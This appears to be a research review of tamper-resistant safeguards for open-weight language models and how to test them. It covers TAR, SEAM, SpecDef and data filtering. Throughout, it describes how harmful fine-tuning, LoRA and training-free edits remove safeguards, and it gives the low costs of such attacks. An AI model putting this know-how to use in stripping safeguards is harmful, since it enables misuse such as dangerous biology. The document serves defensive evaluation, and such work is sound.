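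TAR can also make a model harder for legitimate users to adapt. Fine-tuning on economics raised accuracy in that subject from 59.7% to 64.7% and left the biology safeguard almost unchanged. But when TAR stops an attack, the model also loses general ability, so although TAR was designed as an anchoring method, it can behave like a self-destructive one. Legitimate users must therefore keep the restricted subject out of their data, which would be difficult for a hospital or a biology department.

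The compute is cheap by comparison. The researchers used eight A100s and ran 750 rehearsals of 64 steps each, or 48,000 attack steps. With 64 examples per step and an assumed 256 tokens per example, the 6ND formula gives about 26 H100-hours, or $72. This estimate excludes the updates between rehearsals, the time lost moving data, and the failed designs. Very large models would also need enough memory for full training, and Tamirisa and colleagues list scaling up as an unsolved problem.

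### Tying harmful gains to general losses

The last template adds a term that links the two kinds of learning directly:

loss = L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ)

SEAM, by Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, does this with gradients. A gradient lists how much the loss would rise for a small increase in each weight, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Call the gradient on harmful data g_h and the gradient on harmless data g_b. One attack step with learning rate η changes the loss on harmless data by approximately

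−η × (g_h · g_b)

If the gradients for harmful and harmless tasks point in similar directions, the model gets better at harmless tasks as it learns harmful ones. SEAM trains the gradients to point in opposite directions, so that learning harmful tasks makes the model worse at harmless ones. It does this by using the cosine of the angle between the gradients as L_couple and training it towards −1.

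A short attack might end before the damage builds up, so SEAM also makes the model start out worse at predicting harmful answers. The attacker then needs more steps, and each step damages the model further. A third term trains refusals, which keeps the model stable during training. Calculating exactly how each weight affects the angle takes too much computation for a large model, so Wang and colleagues estimate it by comparing gradients at nearby settings of the weights. Even so, the coupling term roughly tripled the training time.

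Before any attack, Llama-2-7B's average benchmark score fell only from 51.6% to 50.8%. After the strongest attack with 1,000 harmful examples, it was below 30%, close to random guessing on some tests. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if harmfulness exceeds 10% while the average benchmark score stays above 30%, and none of the attacks in their main comparison met both conditions.

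One of their other results did meet it. They trained SEAM on seven of a dataset's 14 categories of harm and attacked it with the other seven. The gentlest attack left harmfulness at 11.7% and the benchmark average at 49.7%. The same attack raised the undefended model's harmfulness to 27.1%, so SEAM still helped. But the result shows that a self-destructive model is most exposed to attacks strong enough to teach it some harmful behaviour and too weak to trigger the collapse. In another test, a fifth of the attacker's data was harmful. Harmfulness reached 9.5%, just under the limit, and the benchmark average did not fall.

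### Slowing the attacker's training

These methods use data to teach resistance, and none comes with a guarantee. Other researchers study what limits the speed of fine-tuning in general, and whether a developer can set that limit in advance. *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, a 2025 workshop paper by Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, proposed a lock that makes training too slow and unstable to succeed on any task. They compared it to digital rights management, the technical locks on films and music, which are backed by laws against breaking them.

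The theory concerns curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. Suppose the loss depends on a single weight x and equals (L/2)x², where L is the curvature. The slope is Lx, so a training step with learning rate η changes x to (1 − ηL)x. If η is larger than 2/L, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last, and training diverges. Raising the curvature 10,000-fold therefore makes the largest learning rate an attacker can use 10,000 times smaller.

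For models with many weights, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, start from a standard result about the best method that uses only slopes:

steps ≥ √(2L × d² ÷ ε) − 1

Here d is the distance from the starting weights to the ones the attacker wants, and ε is the error the attacker will accept. Increasing d is hard because a pretrained model is already close to good settings for most tasks. Starting the model in a trap that training cannot escape is also hard, because such traps are rare and difficult to find. The remaining option is to increase L. Multiplying L by 10,000 multiplies the minimum number of steps by about 100. In practice the effect can be more drastic, because once the learning rate is small enough, the updates have no effect on the model.

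Their method, SpecDef, raises the curvature without changing what the model does. Each matrix of weights stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. SpecDef multiplies the largest ones by a factor α and adds a layer that cancels the change:

W = C × W′

W is the original matrix, W′ is the stretched one, and C is the added layer. The output is unchanged, but a small change to C has a very large effect, so ordinary training steps change the model too much. Rosati and colleagues prove that large enough singular values raise the curvature if the stretched directions are suitably aligned with the rest of the network.

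SpecDef took under 15 seconds to apply to ten layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. In separate tests, benchmark scores changed by no more than about one point, even with α at one billion. With α at 10,000, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model broke down within about 10 steps when researchers tried to retrain it on dangerous biology, at every learning rate they tested. But SpecDef blocks harmless training as thoroughly as harmful training, so honest users could not adapt the model either.

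The same paper proves that this kind of lock cannot stop a determined attacker. If M is the largest singular value and the model has n layers, an attacker can reduce M to its k-th root by adding at most (k − 1) × n layers. The developer can raise M as high as the computer's arithmetic allows, but the size of the model the attacker needs grows much more slowly. In tests on a 360-million-parameter model with every layer protected, the attacker needed a model about four times as large when α, the lock's strength, was 100,000 and ten times as large when it was 10 million, so a hundredfold increase in α made the required model only about two and a half times larger.

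How much that deters someone depends on the size of the model. If the tenfold figure held for other models, the 49-cent fine-tuning run in the worked example would cost about $5, and someone fine-tuning a model as large as Inkling would need about 20 terabytes of memory instead of two. These figures may be too high, because the researchers accept that SpecDef is not secure against an attacker who recognizes the added layers. They think it is best used to prevent accidents, such as honest users unknowingly weakening a model's refusals.

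### What each design assumes about the attacker

| Method | Assumption about the attacker | Cost to the developer and honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | Harmful training disturbs the activations no more than the rehearsed amount | Extra training before release |
| RepNoise | The attacker's data resembles the developer's harmful examples | Up to two points on benchmarks, and paired safe and unsafe examples |
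| TAR | The attack resembles the rehearsed ones and lasts hundreds of steps, not thousands | 7.5 to 12.6 points on unrelated subjects |
| SEAM | The attacker cannot learn harmful behaviour while protecting general ability | About one point on benchmarks, and roughly triple the training time |
| SpecDef | The attacker trains the model as released and does not restructure it | No further training of any kind |

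Vaccine was also designed for a different setting, in which a company fine-tunes models for its customers and controls the training. With open weights, the developer can apply only the part of the method that comes before release.

Zloczower and colleagues argue that every template has the same problem. The developer has to choose a size of disturbance, a set of harmful data or a length of attack, but attackers don't have to stay within that choice after release. Training the defence for longer doesn't solve this, because the attacker still chooses after the developer does. All of these methods also assume the attacker will fine-tune the model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out that people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal activations at much lower cost.

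### What the developers claimed

Rosati and colleagues presented RepNoise as the first defence for text-generating models that works when the developer has no control over the model after release, but they warned that a thorough search for attack settings could defeat it.

Tamirisa and colleagues claimed that attackers could not remove TAR's safeguards even after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, although their own LoRA results are an exception. They also accepted that tamper resistance mainly raises an attacker's initial cost. Under the same assumptions as before, a 500-step attack on an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 minutes on an H100 and costs 75 cents. Even if TAR had stopped every attack of that length, this would have shown only that removing the safeguards costs more than 75 cents in compute, plus the labour of finding an attack that works.

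Wang and colleagues made a stronger claim for SEAM, writing that it creates "a no-win situation for adversaries", who get either a harmless model or a useless one. They tested it on models of up to 8 billion parameters and left open whether someone could design an attack that teaches a specific harmful task while preserving the model's other abilities.

Rosati and colleagues made the most limited claim for their method, concluding that slowing convergence can deter attackers with little skill or money but would not stop a state that wanted to develop weapons. They suggested looking to hardware and cryptography for stronger guarantees. Researchers at Apple are more optimistic about a different method, which they claim withstands attackers who know exactly how it works. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* describes replacing parts of the model with deeper networks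 that need much more memory to train but add proportionately less to the cost of running it.

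## How to test whether a safeguard lasts

A durability test can only show that particular attacks failed, and a real attacker can use others. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points to the burglary ratings of safes as a better kind of claim. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A claim about a model's safeguard should likewise name the attacks and the budget it withstood.

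An evaluator who has both the defended model and the original it was built from can proceed as follows:

1. Attack the undefended original and confirm that the attack works.
2. Attack the defended model with many training settings, repeating each attack with different random seeds.
3. Keep the attacks running well beyond the length the defence was designed for, and test the model along the way.
4. Measure general ability every time harmfulness is measured.
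5. Try changes other than fine-tuning, including some that need no training.
6. Report the cheapest attack that produced a harmful and capable model, with its full cost.

Published studies show what goes wrong when a test leaves one of these out.

### An undefended control

A failed attack is no evidence for a defence if the same attack would also have failed on the undefended model. *Fool's Gold* (2026), a study of a defence meant to deceive attackers, set a rule before taking measurements that it would include a model only if an attack on the undefended version produced harmful answers that were accurate often enough to pass a preset threshold.

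The undefended control also shows how much harm an attack can achieve. Zloczower and colleagues attacked six of the fifteen defences they surveyed. On Llama-3.1-8B, at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527. The undefended model reached only 0.528 under the same attack, so scores near the middle of a scale that runs to 1 did not indicate partial protection.

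A defended model has to be compared with the same model without the defence. In *TamperTest*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) compared three defended versions of Llama 3 8B with the undefended Llama 3.1 8B, a later release. The best defended version scored 0.321 on their combined measure of safety and ability, and Llama 3.1 scored 0.316. The difference could easily come from the base models. It is also too small to mean much, because they used 100 questions per benchmark, so each accuracy figure has a sampling error of about five percentage points.

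### Seeds, software and settings

Qi and colleagues retested RepNoise and TAR on the models their designers had released, mostly using the kinds of attack the designers claimed to defend against. Small changes to the tests overturned the published conclusions.

One change was the random seed, which sets the order of the training examples. RepNoise's original test code never shuffled the examples, so each attack always gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the worst run left the defended model almost as harmful as undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat. They did the same with three attacks on TAR, two of which had completely failed in the original tests. In at least one run of each attack, accuracy on dangerous biology questions rose above 60%, compared with 71% for the undefended model.

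Even five runs may be too few. If each run succeeds with probability p, then n runs all fail with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

An attack that succeeds in 45% of runs would still fail five times in a row 5% of the time, so five straight failures can't rule out a success rate that high. Ruling out a success rate above 5% with the same confidence takes 59 failures in a row. An attacker with a 20% chance of success per run who tries ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

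The training software also affected the results. RepNoise's designers had written their own training program, which treated the blank filler at the end of each example as text to learn. When Qi and colleagues switched to Hugging Face's standard trainer and corrected this, the defended model became as vulnerable as the undefended one. Evaluators have no reason to rely on untested attack code, since they can use the same public tools as attackers. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) count this among the benefits of open weights in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written jointly by the safety organization Concordia AI and Zhipu (under its international name, Z.AI).

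An attack on TAR that sometimes failed became reliable after a modest change to the training schedule, which required no noticeable extra resources. Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR had relied on instability in the first few training steps. An evaluator who understands why a defence works can therefore look for conditions that would make it fail, which is more efficient than trying settings at random.

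Averaging results can hide a failure that the tests found. The first version of the TAR paper averaged its biology results over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations on fine-tuning with a single dataset. Only two used LoRA, to which TAR is known to be vulnerable. If 26 attacks left accuracy at 25% and two restored it to 70%, the average would be 28%, barely above guessing. An attacker needs only one method that works, so reports should give the worst result first.

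The test questions also have to be new to the model. In RepNoise's original evaluation, 75.3% of the test questions appeared in the data used for the defence and the attacks, so the results provided little evidence of how well either would work on unfamiliar requests.

### Checking whether the knowledge is gone

The safeguards RepNoise and TAR are supposed to remove harmful information from a model. Qi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on data that did not contain the information. If the information were gone, this training should not bring it back. But 100 harmless examples were enough to make the RepNoise model answer many harmful questions again. The TAR model regained most of its accuracy on dangerous biology after training on text that TAR's designers had meant it to retain.

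Sometimes changing the question format is enough to show that a safeguard is weaker than it seemed. An early TAR model scored about 25% on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, the same as guessing, when the test compared the model's probabilities for the four answer letters. When Qi and colleagues sent the same questions as chat messages and read the full replies, it scored above 45%. The designers then released a second version that stayed near 25% in both formats, but it often replied with nonsense to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?"

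A low score can mean that the model has lost the knowledge, no longer answers in the expected format, or has become incoherent on the whole subject. To tell these apart, an evaluator needs several prompt formats, a set of harmless questions from the same field, and a fine-tuning run on unrelated data.

### Searching for the strongest attack

Choosing a few attack settings by hand leaves too much to luck. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the Waterloo and FAR.AI study mentioned earlier, automated the search for settings. It subjected 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters to nine kinds of tampering, some harmful and some harmless in intent. For every pair of model and attack, a search program tried 40 combinations of settings, for a total of 7,560 runs.

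From each set of 40 runs, they discarded any that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by more than 10%, then kept the one with the highest harmfulness score. For every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74. Among models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with no special defence, the worst-case scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90.

With well-chosen settings, the kind of attack mattered less than might be expected. The six harmful attacks that changed the weights had average harmfulness scores between 0.76 and 0.84, so blocking only the most effective one would help little. Fine-tuning on harmless data also made the model more harmful, with little loss of ability.

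A smaller set of tests showed no sign that larger models are safer. After 30 trials with harmful LoRA fine-tuning, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. Under a second kind of attack, the two Qwen models scored 0.88 and 0.89. Nobody has run a comparable search on models with a trillion parameters, where each trial would need a cluster.

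Five of the 21 models were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, released by the designers of the defences. Four did little or nothing against harmful attacks, while the fifth, TAR, lowered the worst-case score by 0.12. But before any attack, the TAR model answered only about 18% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Some of this drop came from the model ignoring the required answer format, and the rest from wrong answers.

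Hossain and colleagues then built each of seven defences into three models. With four of them, average harmfulness after malicious attacks stayed within 0.04 of the undefended level on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. A fifth, TAR, lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. The other two defences removed nearly all of the Llama models' general knowledge, and attacks still raised average harmfulness to at least 0.70.

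These defences ran with default settings while the attacks were carefully tuned, so the researchers also tuned two of the defences. Against full-strength LoRA fine-tuning, harmfulness was still at least 0.82 in every case. The tuning did help against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data, where a defence called Booster lowered the harmfulness score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. This weaker attack is closer to what happens when a business fine-tunes on a carelessly cleaned dataset, so such defences may still be worth having against accidents.

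Few evaluators have the resources for thousands of runs per study, and Casper and colleagues point out that researchers do not yet have a general understanding of which attacks a test can safely leave out.

### Letting the attack continue

Zloczower and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker keeps training. They built the six defences into four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and fine-tuned each defended model with LoRA on 9,000 harmful examples at three learning rates, which gave 72 runs. Each run made three passes over the data, or 3,375 steps. They measured harmfulness and ability at 21 points during training, and they trained and measured the undefended models in the same way.

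In all 72 runs, the model ended up more harmful than it started. The harmfulness score rose by 0.372 on average, with increases ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. In most runs, harmfulness began rising during the first pass over the data, at about the same point as in the undefended model, so many of the defences did little even to delay the increase.

Even the longest attack was cheap. Each example had at most 512 tokens, so a full run processed no more than 13.8 million tokens. By the 4ND formula, processing that many with an 8-billion-parameter model takes an H100 about 18 minutes and costs 84 cents.

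The one combination that lasted was a defence called VAA applied to the model Zephyr-7B, which kept harmfulness at or below 0.069 at every learning rate. But the defended Zephyr was less capable. It started with an average of 42.5% on four ability tests, compared with 66.4% for the ordinary version, and fell to 37.8% at the highest learning rate. VAA did not do as well on the other models, so the result may be particular to Zephyr.

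The study has limits, most of them listed in the paper. It ran each attack with one seed and one dataset, and lengthened the attacks by repeating examples rather than adding new ones. It tested six of the fifteen defences, and none from RepNoise's family. It also does not show whether VAA would have protected Zephyr for 10,000 steps, because even the longest attack was shorter than that. However, more seeds and better data could only have made the attacks look stronger, so these limits do little to weaken the finding that some defences failed.

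### Measuring ability beside harm

When Hossain and colleagues dropped their 10% limit and looked only for the highest harmfulness score, full fine-tuning reduced Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%. A test that ignored this loss would exaggerate the danger, because such an inaccurate model could give little practical help.

Ability fell in some of the 72 runs and rose in others. Qwen3-8B with VAA ended with a harmfulness score of 0.241, but its ability fell from 45.5% to 25.5%, so the attacker gained little. On Zephyr with CTRAP, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 while ability fell only from 57.4% to 50.1%, although CTRAP is a self-destructive defence that was supposed to leave the attacker with a similarly weakened model. When an attack broke Vaccine on Llama-2-7B, ability rose from 45.1% to 53.7%.

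A defence can itself damage a model, and a limit on how much ability an attack may destroy does not catch that damage. The evaluator should therefore also compare the defended model with the undefended one before any attack, using tests that the defence's designers did not choose. TAR's designers reported a drop of about ten points in general knowledge, which Qi and colleagues confirmed. Qi and colleagues also found that accuracy fell from 74.4% to 4.8% on grade-school mathematics problems and from 54.7% to 21.1% on programming problems.

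Adding a safeguard can also weaken a model's other safety properties. TAR was designed to block access to one kind of dangerous knowledge, but it weakened the model's refusals of other harmful requests. The TAR model complied with 18.8% of one set of such requests, compared with 4.3% for the original Llama 3.

### Changes other than fine-tuning

People can alter a model by deleting some of its weights, merging it with another model, compressing it or manipulating its activations as it runs. Casper and colleagues note that each of these methods has weakened safeguards in at least one study, but that hardly anyone has deliberately tried them against tamper-resistant models.

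Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that defences built to stop fine-tuning can fail against much cheaper changes that involve no training.

They also propose a repair, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which simulates one of these cheaper changes during training, as TAR does with fine-tuning. In each round, the training program applies the change to the model in several ways and picks the version that best predicts harmful answers. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same change would make the model worse at predicting those answers. A second term in the loss trains the unaltered model to keep refusing. Developers can add ART to an existing defence.

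On a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters, ART alone reduced the success rate of the rehearsed change from 93% to 49%, but the model also began refusing 11% of harmless requests. On Llama-3.1-8B, ART reduced the rate from 99% to 65%, but fine-tuning, which costs more, worked as well as before. Combining ART with TAR gave the best balance on Llama. The rehearsed change succeeded 67% of the time and fine-tuning 43%, compared with 83% and 50% for TAR alone. These gains are modest, and they come from anticipating one more attack, so they don't show how well the safeguards would resist a different one.

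*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* recommends that developers test a model at the level of its prompts, internal activations and weights before release. The cheapest tests should come first, because if a different prompt is enough to get past a safeguard, the evaluator doesn't need to rent a GPU to find out what removing it costs.

### Steps, tokens and dollars

Researchers have not agreed on a unit for measuring durability. Most count training steps, which is misleading because a step can contain any number of examples. The table shows what the attacks from three studies would cost at the October price of $2.74 an hour for an H100. The two figures for Qi and colleagues are based on their own rough measurements of the operations involved. The other two are upper limits for an 8-billion-parameter model.

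| Attack | Steps | Examples per step | Examples in total | Compute cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, largest repeat of RepNoise's tests | 2,500 | 4 | 10,000 | $0.17 |
| Qi and colleagues, a typical attack on TAR | 1,000 | 64 | 64,000 | $1.69 |
| Dahlgren and Muhamed | 500 | 8 | 4,000 | Up to $0.75 |
| Zloczower and colleagues | 3,375 | 8 | 27,000 | Up to $0.84 |

The RepNoise attack took two and a half times as many steps as the TAR attack and cost a tenth as much.

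There is a deeper problem with counting steps. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define recovery time as the number of steps an attack needs to bring the model's error on harmful data below a chosen level:

recovery time = the first step t at which L_harmful(θₜ) ≤ ε

The speed at which a model learns can change even when its behaviour does not. Suppose part of a model multiplies two weights, a and b. Setting both to 1 gives the same output as setting a to 2 and b to ½. But one small step of plain gradient descent changes the product by an amount proportional to a² + b², which is 2 in the first case and 4.25 in the second, so the second version learns about twice as fast.

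Large models contain many such pairs. Rosati and colleagues rewrote the weights of a 6.9-billion-parameter model without changing its answers, which raised the number of steps an attack needed to reach 60% accuracy on its training questions from 125 to 225. The attack took 150 steps on a version of the model whose developers had filtered dangerous biology out of its training data. Rewriting the weights therefore slowed the attack more than filtering did, though it removed no knowledge. The researchers tested three seeds with a simple training method, and the effects may be larger or smaller with the methods attackers normally use. A step count also applies only to the version of the weights that was attacked, and an attacker may be able to switch to a version that can be trained faster.

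Tokens are a better unit because, for a given model, compute is proportional to the number of tokens. Zloczower and colleagues plot harmfulness against tokens, but they count only the tokens in the answers. Different models also split the same text into different numbers of tokens.

The tamper resistance integral, which Dahlgren and Muhamed propose, tries to summarize a whole attack in one number. At each step t they calculate

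score(t) = safety(t) × ability(t)

Safety is the share of dangerous biology questions that the model gets wrong, and ability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The integral adds up this score over the attack. The published values are all below 1, so they are evidently averages per step.

Testing throughout the attack, rather than only at the end, distinguishes a model that stays safe for 400 steps and then collapses from a less durable one that fails at step 50, even if both finish in the same state. Multiplying safety by ability at each step also prevents a model from scoring well by being safe only while it is useless. Suppose safety is 0.9 and ability is 0.3 for half the attack, and the reverse for the other half. The integral is 0.27, whereas averaging each number separately and then multiplying would give 0.36.

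But the integral is a poor guide to how hard a safeguard is to remove. Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model with no tamper-resistant training, had the highest score of the eleven models, 0.358. A model that learned little biology can score well without resisting tampering. One that guessed at every four-option question would score 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19, which is more than TAR's score (0.145 in the paper's table, 0.161 in its text). Dahlgren and Muhamed report that scores stayed stable when they varied the attack settings, but every attack trained all the weights, so none used LoRA, which had already defeated TAR.

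For someone deciding whether to release a model, money and labour are the most useful units, because they can be compared with what an attacker has. A dollar figure should include failed runs and the search for settings:

expected compute cost = (cost of one run ÷ chance that it works) + cost of the search

If one in five runs of the $1.69 attack on TAR succeeded, the expected cost of a success would be $8.45. A 40-trial search beforehand would add $68. Because prices change, the evaluator should report tokens, model size and training method along with the dollar cost, so that anyone can recalculate it later.

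### What outside tests support

Casper and colleagues reviewed the evidence and estimated that the best tamper-resistant models withstand only several hundred steps of harmful fine-tuning when outsiders test them. Ordinary safety training and attempts to remove knowledge after pretraining have usually failed within dozens of steps. Designers often report that their safeguards resist thousands or tens of thousands of examples.

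Part of that gap may come from the units, since 300 steps of 64 examples each is 19,200 examples. Units don't explain the gap for TAR, because the first version of its paper claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps and Qi and colleagues broke it within 1,000 steps. Casper and colleagues add that longer-lasting defences tend to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency substantially, as VAA did on Zephyr.

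An attack of several hundred steps costs very little. Even a search of 40 trials, each a 500-step attack at 75 cents, costs only about $30. Casper and colleagues expect that an attack of several thousand steps might still take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They doubt that anyone has yet shown tamper resistance can be a meaningful barrier to misuse, and they leave open whether the difficulty of obtaining harmful training data might be a better one.

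## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Outside testers have broken tamper-resistant training for a few dollars. Data filtering starts earlier, by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model.

### Why missing knowledge should cost more

Restoring knowledge that was left out of training should take far more text than removing refusals, because the model has to learn the missing knowledge instead of just giving access to what it already knows. Similarly, the Tajik models needed far more text to improve in comprehension than to write the language.

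Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains why biology may suit this approach. Much biological knowledge consists of specific experimental findings, such as protocols, conditions and results, which a model learns from particular documents and cannot easily work out. Someone restoring the knowledge would need those documents or equivalent ones. The company still treats the approach as an open research question, because a model that reasons well might re-derive what its developer removed, and the line between dangerous and ordinary technical knowledge may be too unclear to separate the two.

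### How a filter works

A pretraining collection holds hundreds of millions of documents, too many to examine closely, so developers begin with a screen that takes little compute. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built one for biology that could be relevant to weapons. They had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 relevant papers, then dropped the terms that were also common in general biology, which left 6,178. A simple program searched every pretraining document for these terms and cleared the 91.58% that contained fewer than two, without using a GPU.

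The second stage is a classifier, a small language model that checks whether a flagged document concerns the subject. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs on 198,184 labelled documents. Some were papers rewritten as lectures, exams or articles, so that the classifier would learn to recognise the subject and not just the style of a scientific paper.

In one test the word screen caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. A developer can accept losing the irrelevant ones or use the classifier to keep more of them. The researchers' "strong" filter discarded everything the screen flagged, which was 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in a shorter final phase with more scientific text. Their "weak" filter also discarded everything flagged in pretraining, but it added the classifier in the final phase and removed only 4.96% of documents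 there. Using both stages throughout, including building the classifier, would add 0.83% to the compute needed to train the model.

### What the filtered models lost

O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. They measured dangerous knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP, the test used on TAR. Someone who knows no biology can score 46% on these questions by always picking the longest answer, so the researchers removed 405 questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, the model rated each possible answer without seeing the others.

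| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, 868 questions | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% | 25% |
| Answers rated separately, 1,076 questions | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% | 25% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% | — |

Another table in the paper gives the filtered models' multiple-choice scores as 34.7% and 33.9%, but the difference is unimportant. On the second test, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. Their above-chance scores on multiple choice may come from tricks for spotting the right option, as the researchers suspect, or from general biology that the filter left in. Filtering hardly changed the models' general ability.

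The unfiltered model had little of this knowledge to begin with, however. It scored 52.8% on the full set of questions, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 70.5% in the TAR tests. The researchers had stopped training once their model passed 50%, to save money for the filtering experiments. Their results don't show how much knowledge a filter would keep out of a model that learns more from each document.

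### The price of putting the knowledge back

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. They report that the filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the best post-training defences they tested. That step count is slightly high, since 305 million tokens make about 9,300 steps at the maximum of 32,768 tokens each (16 examples of 2,048 tokens).

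By the 6ND formula, one such attack takes

6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million = 1.26 × 10¹⁹ operations

An H100 needs 8.8 hours for that, which costs $24 at the October price. With LoRA, it would take 5.8 hours and cost $16. The researchers recorded about 17 hours on two H200s, or 34 GPU-hours, for two full and two LoRA attacks, which is close to the 29 GPU-hours the formula gives. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that a single full attack takes about 10 H200-hours, or $50 at $5 an hour.

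This cost matches the tens of dollars that Casper and colleagues warned of. Eight H100s would need more than an hour, so their estimate of minutes holds only for someone with a cluster. The first two authors, Casper and O'Brien, also led the filtering study, so the criticism comes from insiders.

It is less clear what $24 of training achieves. O'Brien and colleagues present 305 million tokens as the length of attack their models withstood, while Maiwald and colleagues read the same result as the amount of training needed to recover the lost performance. O'Brien and colleagues also report only the average of four attacks, which can hide how well the most effective one worked. A 40-trial search for better settings would cost about $960 if each trial ran at full length. A similar search against TAR costs $68, so filtering raises the removal cost from almost nothing to an amount that a hobbyist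 could pay.

Filtering has a clearer advantage when fine-tuning weakens safeguards by accident. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on ordinary encyclopedia text, the models still lacked the dangerous knowledge. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training defence that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text.

### Whether data is the real barrier

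These prices apply only if the attacker already has the right text. O'Brien and colleagues think that obtaining it may be the main bottleneck. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and the researchers suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help.

The $200,000 is only a rough guide to an attacker's costs. It includes writing the exam questions, which an attacker would not need. The training texts were published papers, a fairly harmless stand-in for truly hazardous material, which could be much harder to assemble. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the link between the effort put into such a dataset and its effect on a model is poorly understood.

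OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss supports the idea that expertise matters. Before the model's release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained it to be as capable as possible in biology. They note in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that building some of the datasets probably took more expertise than a novice has. But Maiwald and colleagues note that most of the relevant data for protein models is already public.

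As with refusals, only the first person has to pay this cost. And nobody needs to restore the missing knowledge to a filtered model if an equally capable one trained on unfiltered data is available to download.

### Why halving the data did little

Partial filtering may achieve almost nothing. For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused the filters for hazardous material from its earlier model GPT-4o and cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. It made no such cut for o4-mini, a closed model that performed about as well on general tests. Wallace and colleagues removed both models' refusals and compared them on biology. If the cut had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse than o4-mini, but it did not.

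The two models may differ in other ways, which makes this comparison weaker than one between otherwise identical models. Still, the result is unsurprising, because the same fact usually appears in many documents and a model trained on half of them can still learn it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in a controlled experiment on keeping a small model from learning Spanish. When the filter missed even a little of the Spanish text, the model became much better at predicting Spanish.

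OpenAI also drew a more hopeful conclusion, that if halving the data barely weakened the model, an attacker may gain little by training it on more biology text. That would be reassuring only if the model's knowledge were already low. The small effect could equally mean that the model had learned most of what it could from those datasets.

### Supplying the missing text in the prompt

A filtered model can also use information in its prompt that it never learned in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they were given the abstract. Anyone who connects a filtered model to a search tool can therefore restore some of the missing knowledge without further training.

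How much this matters depends on the task. If a search finds the dangerous passage, the person could have read it without the model. But a long project requires knowing what to look for and which of many sources to trust. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own field better than novices do, and they expect the same may hold for models. They know of no direct test of this in large models.

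Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model kept it from using the abstracts it was given. Fine-tuning then undid that protection, and no model in the study withstood the combination of fine-tuning and supplied text.

### Which harms filtering suits

Filtering works best on exact knowledge that appears in a small share of documents, as much of specialist science does. O'Brien and colleagues contrast such knowledge with propensities, such as a toxic tone or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. These propensities do not depend on rare facts. They tested models that another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful content, and these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. According to Casper and colleagues, removing only a niche topic within a science has not produced durable safeguards either.

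Removing a subject from a model's training data need not make it harder to teach the model to refuse questions on that subject, but the method of removal matters. Some researchers have worried that a model must know about a subject to refuse questions on it. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous field. They removed medical words and phrases from the training text of a 1.8-billion-parameter model, then trained it to refuse medical questions. It refused them twice as often as an unfiltered model did and still answered ordinary questions. A model trained with whole medical documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

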